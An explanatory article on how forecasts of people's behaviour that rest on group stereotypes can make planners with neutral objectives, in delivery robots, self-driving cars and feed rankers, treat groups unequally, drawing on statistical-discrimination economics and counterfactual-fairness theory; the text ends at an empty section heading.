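# How stereotyped forecasts of people can make a neutral planner treat groups unequally

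## How does an agent use forecasts of people when it plans?

Automated systems that act among people usually depend on forecasts of what those people will do or want. A delivery robot has to anticipate whether the person ahead will stop or keep walking, and a social media feed ranks posts by how likely its reader is to click on them. The system then picks the action that scores best given the forecast. If the forecasts rely on stereotypes about a group, such as older people or wheelchair users, the system may act differently toward people who differ only in their group, even though nobody wrote a preference for one group into its goals.

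### A robot at a doorway

A delivery robot is rolling down an office corridor toward a narrow doorway while a person walks toward the same doorway from the other side. The robot's cameras and laser scanner measure where the person is, how fast they are moving and which way they face. This step is called perception, and we assume for now that it works perfectly.

The measurements go to the forecast model, or predictor, which predicts what a person will do, choose or like. It uses the last few seconds of the person's movement to estimate the probability of each move they might make in the next few. Suppose it gives a 10 percent chance that the person will step into the doorway as the robot rolls through, and a 90 percent chance that they will turn toward the lift.

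The robot can go now or wait three seconds. To compare these options, the system needs an objective, meaning the penalties and rewards by which it scores outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each second of delay loses 1 point and bumping into someone loses 50. If the forecast gives a 10 percent chance of a collision, going now has an expected loss of 0.10 × 50 = 5 points, while waiting loses 3. The planner, the part that compares possible actions using the forecasts and picks one, therefore chooses to wait. If the forecast were 4 percent, going would have an expected loss of only 2 points, and the planner would choose to go. The two options are equal at 6 percent. The person's actual intentions affect this calculation only through the forecast.

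Real planners use the same parts in longer calculations. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) defines each part for a ground robot whose route crosses a person's. The objective adds up the robot's squared distance from its goal and the squared effort of its movements over a short stretch of future time steps. The planner handles collisions separately from that sum, by choosing only movements that keep the probability of a collision at every step below a limit, which was 5 percent in the simulation. A limit of zero would be safer, but the robot would then always plan for the worst case and get little done.

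Their forecast model assumes that the person is also heading somewhere and taking a sensible route. At each step it assigns half of the probability to the move that would serve the person best and spreads the other half evenly over 25 possible velocities, from standing still to running. The best move depends on whether the person cares about avoiding the robot. Some people do not, because they have not seen it or because they rely on it to avoid them. The simulated robot starts with even odds that the person cares and updates them by Bayes' rule as the person moves. The best move has a probability of 0.52 (0.5 + 0.5/25) and every other move 0.02. So if the person makes a sidestep that would be best only for someone who cares about avoiding the robot, the probability that they care rises from 50 percent to 0.52/(0.52 + 0.02), or about 96 percent. Real people are surely less predictable, but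 the calculation shows how quickly informative individual behavior can displace a starting assumption.

### The same parts in a car and in a feed

A self-driving car might need to forecast where a pedestrian will be in 1.5 seconds. At an ordinary walking pace, the pedestrian will move about two meters in that time, which can be enough to take them from the kerb into the lane.

Many cars have separate software modules for perception, forecasting and planning. The planner receives the predicted paths of everyone nearby and looks for the path of its own that scores best on a set of criteria. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists distance, comfort, safety, energy use and collision risk among the usual criteria. The planner in *Post-interactive Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) multiplies terms for ride comfort, lane keeping and safety by weights,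 squares the results and minimises their sum. Other planners first list candidate paths. The planner in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) starts with fifteen, combining five target speeds with three sideways positions a meter apart. It then adds some that change lanes and uses the forecasts mainly to check the candidates for collisions. None of these criteria depends on who the pedestrian is.

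Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether better forecasts improve driving by giving existing research planners the paths that other road users really went on to take. The planners did no better than with their usual forecasts. In one simulated intersection, a planner with perfect forecasts hit a pedestrian it had avoided when using its own noisy ones. The experiment covers only a few research systems in simulation, so it hardly proves that forecasts are unimportant, and a planner that made proper use of them might well behave differently. But it does mean that an error in a forecast doesn't necessarily become an error in how the car treats people. In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) likewise complain that most benchmarks in their field score the forecast model in isolation, although gains there need not carry over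 to the full system.

Unlike the car, which forecasts movement, a recommender system forecasts taste. The social network X released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported. According to X's documentation, a transformer (the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots) takes in a user's history of engagement and predicts the probabilities of various kinds of engagement with each candidate post. Each post's final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. The transformer is the forecast model, the weights are the objective, and the planner does little more than filter and sort the posts.

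The platform chooses the weights. When the company, then still called Twitter, released an earlier version of its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the predicted probability of negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", had a high weight, and that platforms change such weights often. Two feeds with identical forecasts but different weights can therefore show a user quite different things, just as a robot that gives less weight to delay would wait at more doorways.

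### Where the forecasts come from

In *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*, Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019) divide methods for forecasting movement into three groups. Some extrapolate from the laws of motion, some reason from a person's likely goals, as Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's robot does, and the rest learn patterns from recordings of how people have moved. Learned models of various kinds now dominate the field.

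Forecasting models usually learn from records of what people did. *Intention Enhanced Diffusion Model for Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses two public collections of pedestrian recordings, covering five scenes and cut into eight-second clips. The model receives the first 3.2 seconds of each clip and predicts the remaining 4.8. The recording contains the rest of the walk, so nobody needs to label the right answer by hand. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predicted paths are, on average, close to the recorded ones. A recommender learns in much the same way from its logs, where the right answer is whether the user clicked.

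A model trained this way learns what people did in the places where they happened to be recorded. Wang and colleagues call every dataset, however large, a narrow snapshot of real behavior, and a dataset of five scenes is very narrow.

### How group information gets in

Group membership enters a forecast most directly through a label, which is a recorded or inferred attribute such as age band, gender, race or disability. Rudenko and colleagues list age, gender and personality among the cues that some forecast models take as inputs. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) cites a robot that navigates with gender-specific behavior.

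Labels can carry real information. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh give the example of a driver who slows down near playing children but not near adults, because a child may run into the street. They also class blind people and children among those who do not recognise danger. Their own forecast model takes no such label as an input, but a designer could easily add one by basing the starting odds on age. If a child started at 10 percent instead of 50, the wary sidestep described above would raise the figure to about 74 percent instead of 96. The label would have the most influence before the child had done anything informative, which may be the only moment that matters in traffic. Such a forecast is a stereotype if it gives group membership more weight than the evidence supports.

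Most robot learning systems use no explicit labels, according to Londoño and colleagues. These systems learn from raw input, which contains many proxies, features that carry information about the group label without naming it. Examples include gait, clothing, a person's name and their viewing history. Londoño and colleagues warn that a model trained on recorded walking paths can encode gender even where a human could not tell it from the paths. Deleting the gender column from a dataset therefore does not ensure that a model trained on it will ignore gender.

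A model can also forecast one group less accurately because that group is rare in its training data. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people in the recordings walk and 5 use wheelchairs, and that training minimises the average error. A change to the model that reduces the error by one centimeter for each walker and increases it by fifteen for each wheelchair user still lowers the average, because it removes 95 centimeters of error and adds only 75, so training will favor it. The model can therefore fit wheelchair users badly even if nobody has labelled anyone and it contains nothing a person would recognise as a stereotype about them.

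### Measuring errors and fairness

The standard measure for forecasts of movement is displacement error, the straight-line distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (2026) gives the two common versions. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean over all predicted time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the error at the last step. If a forecast is off by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 meters at three successive steps, its ADE is 0.5 meters and its FDE is 0.9 meters.

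Squared error multiplies each miss by itself before averaging, so large misses dominate the average. In the same example, the last miss is four and a half times as long as the first but counts about twenty times as much. Squared error also works for predictions of things other than location, such as the rating a user will give.

These numbers can miss the errors that matter most to a planner. The average error can be low even when a few forecasts are badly wrong, so the 2026 pedestrian study also counts how many errors exceed a threshold. Some researchers let the model produce several possible paths and report only the error of the best one, as *Deep Learning for Vision-based Prediction* (2020) describes. This makes the forecasts look more useful than they are to a planner, which can't tell in advance which path will turn out best. Displacement error also ignores direction. A forecast that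 puts a pedestrian half a meter too far into the road gets the same score as one that puts them half a meter too far back, although the car might brake only for the first.

Measures of fairness compare groups, and they can disagree. Demographic parity, or equal outcomes across groups, means that the system takes a given action at the same rate for each group. A robot that waits for 40 percent of older people and 40 percent of younger people satisfies this measure, even if it waits for the right younger people and chooses among the older ones more or less at random. Equal error across groups means that the forecasts are equally accurate on average for each group, but this doesn't guarantee similar treatment either. If the forecasts place older people half a meter too near the doorway and younger people half a meter too far from it, the errors are equal in size, but the robot will wait needlessly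 for older people and cut in front of younger ones.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of a loan application, which should get the same answer if the applicant's race or gender were different and all else stayed constant. But it can be unclear what should stay constant. If the person at the doorway had been thirty years older, they might also have walked more slowly. Whether the comparison should keep their actual pace or change it along with their age depends on a causal model of what age affects, and the data alone may not show which model is right.

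Researchers dispute how much this definition adds. Rosenblatt (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any algorithm with counterfactual fairness also has demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes an algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that for any predictor with demographic parity, a critic can find a causal model that fits the data and under which the predictor is counterfactually unfair. Silva's position seems stronger for practical purposes, because an auditor who has the group labels can check equal outcomes by counting, but must commit to a causal model before checking counterfactual fairness.

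### Can a neutral goal produce unequal treatment?

US employment law draws a related distinction. The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, and disparate impact as disproportionate harm to minorities from a practice that isn't intended to discriminate. The scope of disparate-impact liability is now disputed. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, would limit it to practices that suggest likely intentional discrimination. But the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion neither amends the statute nor ends private and state-law claims.

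Here, "unequal treatment" means acting differently toward people who are alike in every relevant way except group. It doesn't imply a legal finding. The doorway robot's objective subtracts the same 50 points for bumping into anyone, and the same amount for a second of delay, whoever causes it. A neutral decision rule consists of an objective and planner like these, with no group term and equal weight on the same outcome for everyone. Can such a rule still lead to unequal treatment if only the forecasts differ by group?

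## When is a forecast about a person a stereotype?

Forecasts can differ by group without being wrong. Older people walk more slowly on average than younger ones, and a forecast model that left this out would make worse predictions at a crossing. So we need to distinguish reasonable uses of group data from stereotypes before asking what a neutral decision rule does with such forecasts.

### How much weight the group deserves

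Suppose an older woman starts crossing a road 7 meters wide at 1.4 meters per second (m/s), while older pedestrians at this crossing average 1.0 m/s. (All numbers here are invented.) A forecast model that weights her own speed and the group average equally predicts a speed of 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.2 m/s and a crossing time of 5.8 seconds. She actually takes 5.0 seconds. If the model puts 0.9 of the weight on her own speed, it predicts 1.36 m/s and 5.1 seconds.

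Using only her own motion would have given exactly the right answer here, but it would be a bad policy in general. The model has perhaps a second of data on her, with some measurement error, and her first steps may be faster or slower than the rest of her walk. When the evidence about an individual is noisy, the group average helps to correct it.

Economists worked out the proper weight decades ago, for hiring. In 1972 Edmund Phelps described an employer who can't observe a worker's skill directly and so combines a test score with what is known about the worker's group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, wrote the resulting forecast as

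forecast = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × individual's score

The weight γ (gamma) is the reliability of the test. It equals the variance of true skill within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's errors. When the test is precise or skill varies widely within the group, γ is close to 1 and the group average hardly affects the forecast.

In the crossing example, suppose that older people's walking speeds have a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s and the model's observation errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. The variances are 0.09 and 0.01, so γ = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. The forecast of 1.36 m/s is therefore the best available, even though it is slightly too slow for this woman. The forecast of 1.2 m/s gives her group five times the weight it should have.

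### Three ways to get it wrong

A model can have the wrong group average. If it uses an average of 0.7 m/s for older pedestrians but properly weights that average against this woman's observed motion, it predicts that she will walk at 1.33 m/s and cross in 5.3 seconds, because her motion corrects most of the error. The error would be much larger before she started walking, when the model has only her age as input. It would then predict a crossing of 10 seconds, while the true average gives 7.

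A model can also have the right average but too little spread, as if older people were all much alike. If its standard deviation is 0.1 m/s instead of 0.3, the formula gives γ = 0.5 and the forecast drops to 1.2 m/s. The narrow spread also makes the model overconfident. If speeds follow a bell curve, about one older pedestrian in six walks more slowly than 0.7 m/s and needs over ten seconds to cross, but under the model the share would be about one in 740.

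A model can also have the right average and spread but still put too much weight on the group, because it treats the evidence about the individual as less informative than it is. This can produce the same forecast of 1.2 m/s, so nobody could tell from that forecast alone whether the model had the wrong spread or underweighted the evidence.

These errors can go in either direction. An older man who walks at 0.6 m/s needs 11.7 seconds to cross, but with equal weights the model predicts 0.8 m/s and 8.8 seconds. A car that relied on these forecasts might wait longer than necessary for the woman and set off while the man was still in the road.

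| Forecast | Woman at 1.4 m/s (takes 5.0 s) | Man at 0.6 m/s (takes 11.7 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and properly weighted | 5.1 s | 10.9 s |
| Group average too low (0.7 m/s) | 5.3 s | 11.5 s |
| Too little spread | 5.8 s | 8.8 s |
| Too much weight on the group | 5.8 s | 8.8 s |

### Accurate and inaccurate beliefs

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for unequal treatment that comes from beliefs about groups rather than dislike of them. In Phelps's theory, the groups differ on average for reasons outside the labor market, and employers know it. In Kenneth Arrow's 1973 theory, employers' beliefs about the groups can help create the difference that makes those beliefs true. Both theories assume that the beliefs are correct.

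Aigner and Cain defended this assumption. They argued that if a firm persistently misjudged a group, it would overpay some workers and underpay others, and competitors who judged better would grow at its expense. They found mistakes an even less plausible explanation than prejudice, because a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction in return for the lost profit.

The argument works only if employers find out that they were wrong. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) note that many decisions bring little or no feedback, and that an employer may reasonably decide that learning more about a group costs too much. They also reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 reported discrimination and 49 tried to separate prejudice from beliefs, but only seven tested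 whether the beliefs were wrong.

In their own experiment, 589 people answered 50 math questions, and another 577 acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 worker profiles and named the highest wage they would pay each worker. The profiles gave the worker's age, gender and country (the United States or India), along with trivia such as a favorite color. An employer who hired someone earned one cent for every question that person had answered correctly.

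Employers offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more than American workers, although the Americans had answered 0.65 more questions correctly. Researchers commonly compare the gap in pay with the gap in performance, and would conclude from this that the employers were prejudiced against Americans. But when Bohren and colleagues asked the employers what they believed, the employers thought, on average, that the Indian workers had answered 2.72 more questions correctly than the Americans. This mistake is more than large enough to explain the gap in pay.

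The employers then learned the true averages and made offers to ten more workers. The premium for Indian workers fell by half, to about 1.1 cents. The penalty for women seems to have grown, from about 1.1 cents to 1.7. Employers had guessed that women answered 1.9 fewer questions correctly than men on average, but the true difference was 3.3. Correcting a false belief can therefore widen a gap as well as narrow it.

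Unlike most research in this area, the experiment measured both the forecasts and the decisions. But the stakes were tiny, and employers also paid tea drinkers half a cent more than coffee drinkers, so there is little reason to trust the smaller gaps.

### How false beliefs arise

People can reach a false belief about a group from true information. Imagine a pool of 80 men and 20 women who are equally good at a task. If a list of top performers includes the best 5 percent of each group, it will have four men and one woman. The list has more men only because the pool did, but someone who saw just the list could take it as evidence that men are better at the task.

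Hagmann, Sajons and Tinsley (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination Against Underrepresented Groups*, tested whether people make this error when they have money at stake. A later version, *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reports four experiments with 9,002 participants. Participants who learned the gender of the top performers in a mostly male pool became less likely to hire women, even where men and women performed equally well. In another experiment, the candidates matched the racial makeup of the United States, and the non-White candidates had performed better. But they made up only about a fifth of the pool, according to HKUST's (2025) summary of the research, so few of them appeared among the top performers, and participants became less likely to hire them.

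In the experiments, these choices came from bad statistical reasoning, not from a wish to discriminate against a particular group. Participants even sought out the information about top performers when they had a choice. This reasoning produces a wrong group average, which can hurt any small group. A forecast model could presumably make a similar error if its training data recorded the successes but not the pool they came from.

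Stereotypes can also form when people exaggerate a real difference between groups. In the model presented in *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016), people judging a group think first of the types that are unusually common in it compared with another group. Floridians seem elderly because old age is more common in Florida than in the rest of the country, but only about 17 percent of Floridians are over 65.

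To express this as a formula, let p(t) be the true share of a group that belongs to type t, and let R(t) be that share divided by the share in the comparison group. In one version of the model, the stereotyped share is

p′(t) = p(t) × R(t)^θ ÷ [sum of p(s) × R(s)^θ over all types s]

where θ (theta) sets the strength of the exaggeration and θ = 0 gives the truth. Suppose that 30 percent of older pedestrians and 10 percent of younger ones are slow walkers. For the older group, R is 3 for slow walkers and 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for everyone else. With θ = 1, the slow walkers count for 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the others for 0.7 × 0.78 = 0.54, so the stereotyped share of slow walkers is 0.9/1.44, or about 62 percent. The same calculation reduces the share among younger pedestrians from 10 percent to about 3. A real difference of 20 percentage points has become one of almost 60.

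When groups differ mainly in their averages, the model predicts that people will exaggerate that difference and often underestimate the spread within each group. But if one group really has more extreme members, the model predicts that people will overestimate its spread. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that Americans may see immigrants this way, as either unskilled or very skilled, with few in between.

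The model also implies that beliefs about a group should depend on which group it is compared with. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by showing 301 people 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, beside a set of boys. When the boys wore the same mix of colors, 35 percent of participants mistakenly thought green was the more common color among the girls. When the boys wore blue instead of green, so that only girls wore green, 46 percent made this mistake. The effect varied a good deal across similar experiments, and the researchers did not ask participants to act on their beliefs.

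Some stereotypes fit the model better than others. In the research that Bordalo and colleagues review, beliefs about race and gender are often roughly accurate, while beliefs about age and politics are more often exaggerated. So it would be a mistake to define stereotypes as exaggerations or to assume that every widely held belief about a group is false.

People can also start with a reasonable belief about a group and then fail to revise it for the individual. *Non-Bayesian Statistical Discrimination* (Campos-Mercade and Mengel, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment that excluded prejudice as a cause. Employers in the experiment hired the disadvantaged group 52 percent less often than they would have if they had updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

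In their second experiment, participants estimated the chance that a candidate was in the top half on a math and logic task, then revised their estimate after each of five pieces of evidence. They started with lower estimates for women. Strong evidence should nearly erase such a difference. Suppose one candidate starts at 50 percent and another at 40, and each receives five good results, each twice as likely for a top performer as for anyone else. By Bayes' rule, their chances rise to 97 and 96 percent. If the employer treats each result as only 1.2 times as likely for a top performer, the estimates rise only to 71 and 62 percent, and most of the original gap remains. In the experiment, after five positive results, the gap between men and women was ten times as large as it should have been.

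Participants were about 7 percentage points less likely to hire women than men. Campos-Mercade and Mengel attribute roughly 40 percent of this gap to the participants' starting beliefs, another 40 percent to poor updating, and the rest to prejudice or unknown causes. Participants underweighted evidence about both men and women and, if anything, updated a little less when judging men. Underweighting evidence about everyone can still hurt one group more if the initial estimate for that group is lower.

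Unlike an error in the group average, giving that average too much weight does the most harm when the evidence about the individual is good, because the forecast should then barely depend on the group.

### A measure for machine learning, and a hard case

Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, offer a definition of stereotyping for machine learning. They describe each person as a point in a space of features, such as test scores or walking speed, and pick one member of the group as its exemplar, the person who stands for the rest. Stereotyping moves everyone else in the group toward the exemplar:

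p_α = (1 − α) × p + α × c

Here p is the person's true position, c is the exemplar and α (alpha) measures the stereotyping. At α = 0 the forecast leaves people at their true positions, and at α = 1 it places them all at the exemplar.

In one test on artificial data, Abbasi and colleagues chose the person with the lowest outcome as the exemplar and moved the rest of that person's group toward the exemplar. A regression model's predictions for the group fell steadily as α rose. The test did not include a planner that acted on these predictions.

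The definition captures two of the faults. A badly chosen exemplar acts like a wrong average, and a large α reduces the spread. But when c is the true group average, the formula has the same form as Aigner and Cain's, with α = 1 − γ. The definition then counts even the best possible forecast for the woman at the crossing as slightly stereotyped, because it has α = 0.1. The equal-weights forecast has α = 0.5.

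So far the measure at least ranks the two correctly. But suppose fog makes the observation less accurate, and its errors now have a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, as large as the spread among older pedestrians. The proper γ falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, so an α of 0.5, which was a serious fault on a clear day, is now correct. A better measure would be the amount by which α exceeds 1 − γ, which is 0.4 on the clear day and zero in the fog. To use it, an auditor would need to know how reliable the individual evidence was, as well as what the forecasts were.

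Abbasi and colleagues also propose a way to correct the distortion. Their method assumes that the groups would otherwise look much the same, which they acknowledge can be wrong, since women are shorter than men on average. A wrong assumption could be dangerous at a crossing, because the correction would treat a real difference in walking speed as a distortion and predict that older people will clear the road sooner than they do.

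### Can an accurate forecast still wrong someone?

Even a model that works correctly will forecast that the woman at the crossing moves a little more slowly than she does. Aigner and Cain would say that this is not discrimination against her in the economic sense. In their setting, an employer who pays each worker the best estimate of their productivity pays each group in line with its average productivity. Some workers get less than they deserve and others more, but this happens within every group whenever information is imperfect.

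They also questioned whether judging someone as an individual is clearly different from judging them as a member of a group. A test score is informative only because of how other people with that score have performed. Similarly, the woman's first few steps help predict her crossing only because people who start at a given pace tend to keep it.

Aigner and Cain cite two economists who disagreed, Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius. They held that treating each person as if they had the average traits of their group is discrimination even if the employer has the average right. Aigner and Cain's own algebra partly supports this view. Of two people with the same true ability, the one from the lower-scoring group will on average get the lower forecast. If younger pedestrians average 1.4 m/s, a younger woman walking at that speed gets a forecast of 1.4 m/s, while an older woman walking at the same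 speed gets 1.36. Improving the estimate of either group's average won't close this gap.

Many people think this is unfair. *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgments via base rate intrusion* describes a conflict in which group averages make judgments about individuals more accurate, but using them is considered unfair and can be illegal. Its experiments removed this conflict by using tasks where the accurate answer was also the fair one, yet participants' judgments were still neither accurate nor fair. So accuracy doesn't always explain why people rely on group data, even where it would be a good defense for doing so.

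Aigner and Cain also give an extreme case in which the employer's beliefs are accurate. Two groups have the same distribution of ability, but the test measures ability perfectly in one group and provides no information about it in the other. If the employer hires only people whose forecast is above the overall average, half of the first group qualifies and nobody in the second does. Even though the employer believes nothing false about either group, it seems a talented member of the second group would have reason to complain.

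Aigner and Cain are surely right that every forecast generalizes from other people, but how heavily it relies on the group also depends on how much effort someone makes to learn about the individual. A better test, or another half second of watching the woman walk, would raise γ and make her age matter less. Her complaint seems strongest when better evidence was easy to get and nobody collected it, and much weaker when the decision couldn't wait.

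## How can a neutral decision rule treat groups unequally?

A planner with no group term in its objective can still act differently toward two people if its forecasts for them differ, even when they are equally likely to get in its way.

### The group enters through the forecast

Let x be everything the system has observed about a person and the scene, possibly including a group label or a proxy. For each action a, the forecast model assigns a probability P(o | x, a) to each outcome o, such as the person stepping into the doorway. The objective gives each combination of action and outcome a score S(a, o). The planner then picks the action with the highest expected score:

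expected score of a = sum over all outcomes o of P(o | x, a) × S(a, o)

The observations x appear in the forecast model P but not in the score S. If two people differ only in their group and P gives them the same probabilities, every action has the same expected score for both. The planner then picks the same action for both, provided it breaks ties the same way for everyone. A neutral decision rule can therefore treat them differently only if their forecasts differ.

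This assumes the observations are right. If the robot's camera mistook a wheelchair for a cart, the error would be in perception, before the forecast. The derivation also works in only one direction, since different forecasts can favor the same action.

### Three people at a doorway

Using simpler invented numbers, suppose the robot at the doorway loses 1 point if it waits. If it goes first, it loses 10 points if the person steps out and nothing otherwise. If the forecast chance of stepping out is p, going first has an expected loss of 10p points, so the robot goes when p is below 0.1.

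Anna and Ben each have a true chance of 0.08. The forecast model treats people in Anna's group as steady and gives her 0.06, but treats people in Ben's group as erratic and gives him 0.14. The robot goes before Anna and waits for Ben. Carol belongs to Anna's group and also gets 0.06, although her true chance is 0.15. The robot goes before her too, with an expected loss of 1.5, when waiting would have meant a loss of 1.

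| Person | True chance | Forecast | Robot's action | Expected cost | Expected cost of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.08 | 0.06 | goes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.08 | 0.14 | waits | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Carol | 0.15 | 0.06 | goes | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The forecast for Ben is badly exaggerated, but it hardly harms him. The robot lets him through, and its owner is slightly delayed. Anna and Carol bear the risk of a collision, so at this doorway it is worse to belong to the group with the good reputation. A lender who used the same kind of forecast would harm Ben instead, by refusing him a loan.

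The cut-off at 0.1 matters as much as the size of the errors. Forecasts of 0.02 and 0.09 would lead to the same action, but forecasts of 0.099 and 0.101 would lead to different ones. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* how far a cut-off can magnify a small difference. In their invented example, 80 percent of male job applicants have degrees in maths and 20 percent in statistics, and the proportions are reversed for women. Maths graduates pass a hiring test 51 percent of the time and statistics graduates 49 percent, so the pass rates for men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. But a model that must predict either "pass" or "fail" with as few mistakes as possible will predict "pass" for every maths graduate and "fail" for every statistics graduate, which means it predicts that 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women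 will pass.

### When only the spread differs

Two people with the same predicted path can also be treated differently if the planner's forecast is less certain for one of them. Suppose the planner must keep the chance of contact to at most 5 percent, the limit Amiri and Hosseinzadeh used in their simulation, and a person's sideways position follows a bell curve around the predicted one. Only errors toward the robot matter. On a bell curve, 5 percent of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations to one side of the center, so the robot needs a clearance of 1.645 times the standard deviation. That is 0.49 meters if the standard deviation is 0.3 meters, and 0.99 meters if it is 0.6. In a corridor that allows 0.8 meters of clearance, the robot will drive past the person with the smaller standard deviation and stop for the other.

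The wider spread may be a mistake. Perhaps both people's positions really have a standard deviation of 0.3 meters, and the model predicts 0.6 for one of them because its training data contained few people from that person's group. Auditors who checked only the displacement error of the predicted path would miss the mistake, since the predicted positions are equally accurate for both people.

Underestimating the spread is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 meters but the model uses 0.3, the robot leaves a gap of 0.49 meters, and the real chance of contact is about one in five, four times the 5% limit.

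### A theorem about the best policies

These examples show that unequal treatment can happen. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves when a system must be unfair in a related way to get the best possible score.

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem. An arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the second. One item is the decision, and at least one is a score, called utility. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe. All the randomness in the model comes from background factors, so once their values are set, everything else is determined. A policy is a rule that turns observations into a decision, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score.

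A policy responds to an attribute, such as race, if changing the attribute and letting the change spread along the arrows would change the decision in at least one setting of the background factors. The attribute has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Despite the word "incentive", the definition doesn't require the system to want anything.

The definition of counterfactual fairness looks similar but concerns probabilities. For a person with attribute a, a policy is fair if

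P(D_a′ = d | observations, a) = P(D = d | observations, a)

for every possible decision d and every alternative attribute a′. Here D is the actual decision and D_a′ is the decision the policy would have made if the attribute had been a′.

According to the theorem, in a model with a single decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) contains an earlier version, in which a fair optimal policy exists exactly when there is no response incentive.

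Half of the proof is easy. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes. The probability of each decision can't change either, so the policy is fair.

For the other half, suppose that some optimal policy is fair. It may still respond to the attribute, because it may choose at random between equally good decisions, and the random choice may come out differently when the attribute changes. For each observation, there is a set of decisions that the policy sometimes takes, and fairness guarantees that changing the attribute doesn't change this set. We can therefore put all possible decisions in a fixed order and define a new policy that always takes the first one in the set. The new policy is also optimal, because an optimal policy gives no probability to inferior decisions. It makes the same decision whatever the attribute, so there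 is no response incentive.

None of this requires a group term in the score. The theorem also covers cases that are not unequal treatment as defined here. If old age makes someone walk slowly and the robot waits because they are slow, the robot responds to age, even though it would wait just as long for a young person at the same pace. Carey and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that counterfactual fairness rules out too many decisions when the attribute works through a reasonable feature, and *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues that a fair decision need not satisfy it. A response incentive is therefore best used as a reason to examine the path from the attribute to the decision.

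Everitt and colleagues describe other limits of the method. It requires knowing the causal diagram, and the diagram alone shows only that a response incentive is possible, not how strong it would be. A robot also makes many decisions per second, though the model can treat the choice of its whole policy as one decision.

### Why deleting the label may not help

In the main example in *Agent Incentives*, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of their education, which affects their grades. Gender affects neither the student's school nor their grades. The score measures only the accuracy of the prediction.

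Gender is an input to the model, but using it does not improve the model's performance, so some optimal policy ignores it. Deleting it would change nothing important. Race is not an input, but it affects which high school a student attends, and every optimal policy may have to use the high school. Since there is no race label to delete, Everitt and colleagues propose removing the high school from the inputs, which also removes information about grades.

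Leaving a group label such as race out of a model can sometimes make its predictions unfair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer predicts accidents from the color of a car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than others. An insurer that looks only at color will overcharge people of that race. Including race in a linear model lets the insurer separate the two reasons for buying a red car, which makes the predictions counterfactually fair.

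Ashurst and colleagues give a similar example. Equal numbers of men and women take a music course, and in each group half have high aptitude and half pass the final test. A model has to predict the final result from an earlier, biased test. All of the high-aptitude men pass the earlier test, but only 90 percent of the high-aptitude women do. Five percent of low-aptitude students also pass it. Without a gender label, the most accurate model gives men an average chance of about 52 percent of passing the final test and women about 48 percent. With the label, it gives both groups 50 percent. For women who failed the earlier test, the prediction rises from 10 to 14 percent, because some of them failed only because the test was biased. For women who passed, it falls slightly, from 90.5 to 90.3 percent, which they may reasonably resent.

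Ashurst and colleagues prove that adding the label removes any incentive to widen the average gap between groups, as long as training rewards the model for predicting the true average outcome. But this result covers only the predictions, and they point out that a planner who applies a cut-off to those predictions can bring the gap back.

So how a planner should treat a label depends on why the proxy is informative. Kusner and colleagues prove that one safe rule is to use only inputs that the attribute doesn't affect. At a doorway, this would rule out gait and walking speed if age affects them, leaving the robot with little information.

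### When the agent's model is wrong

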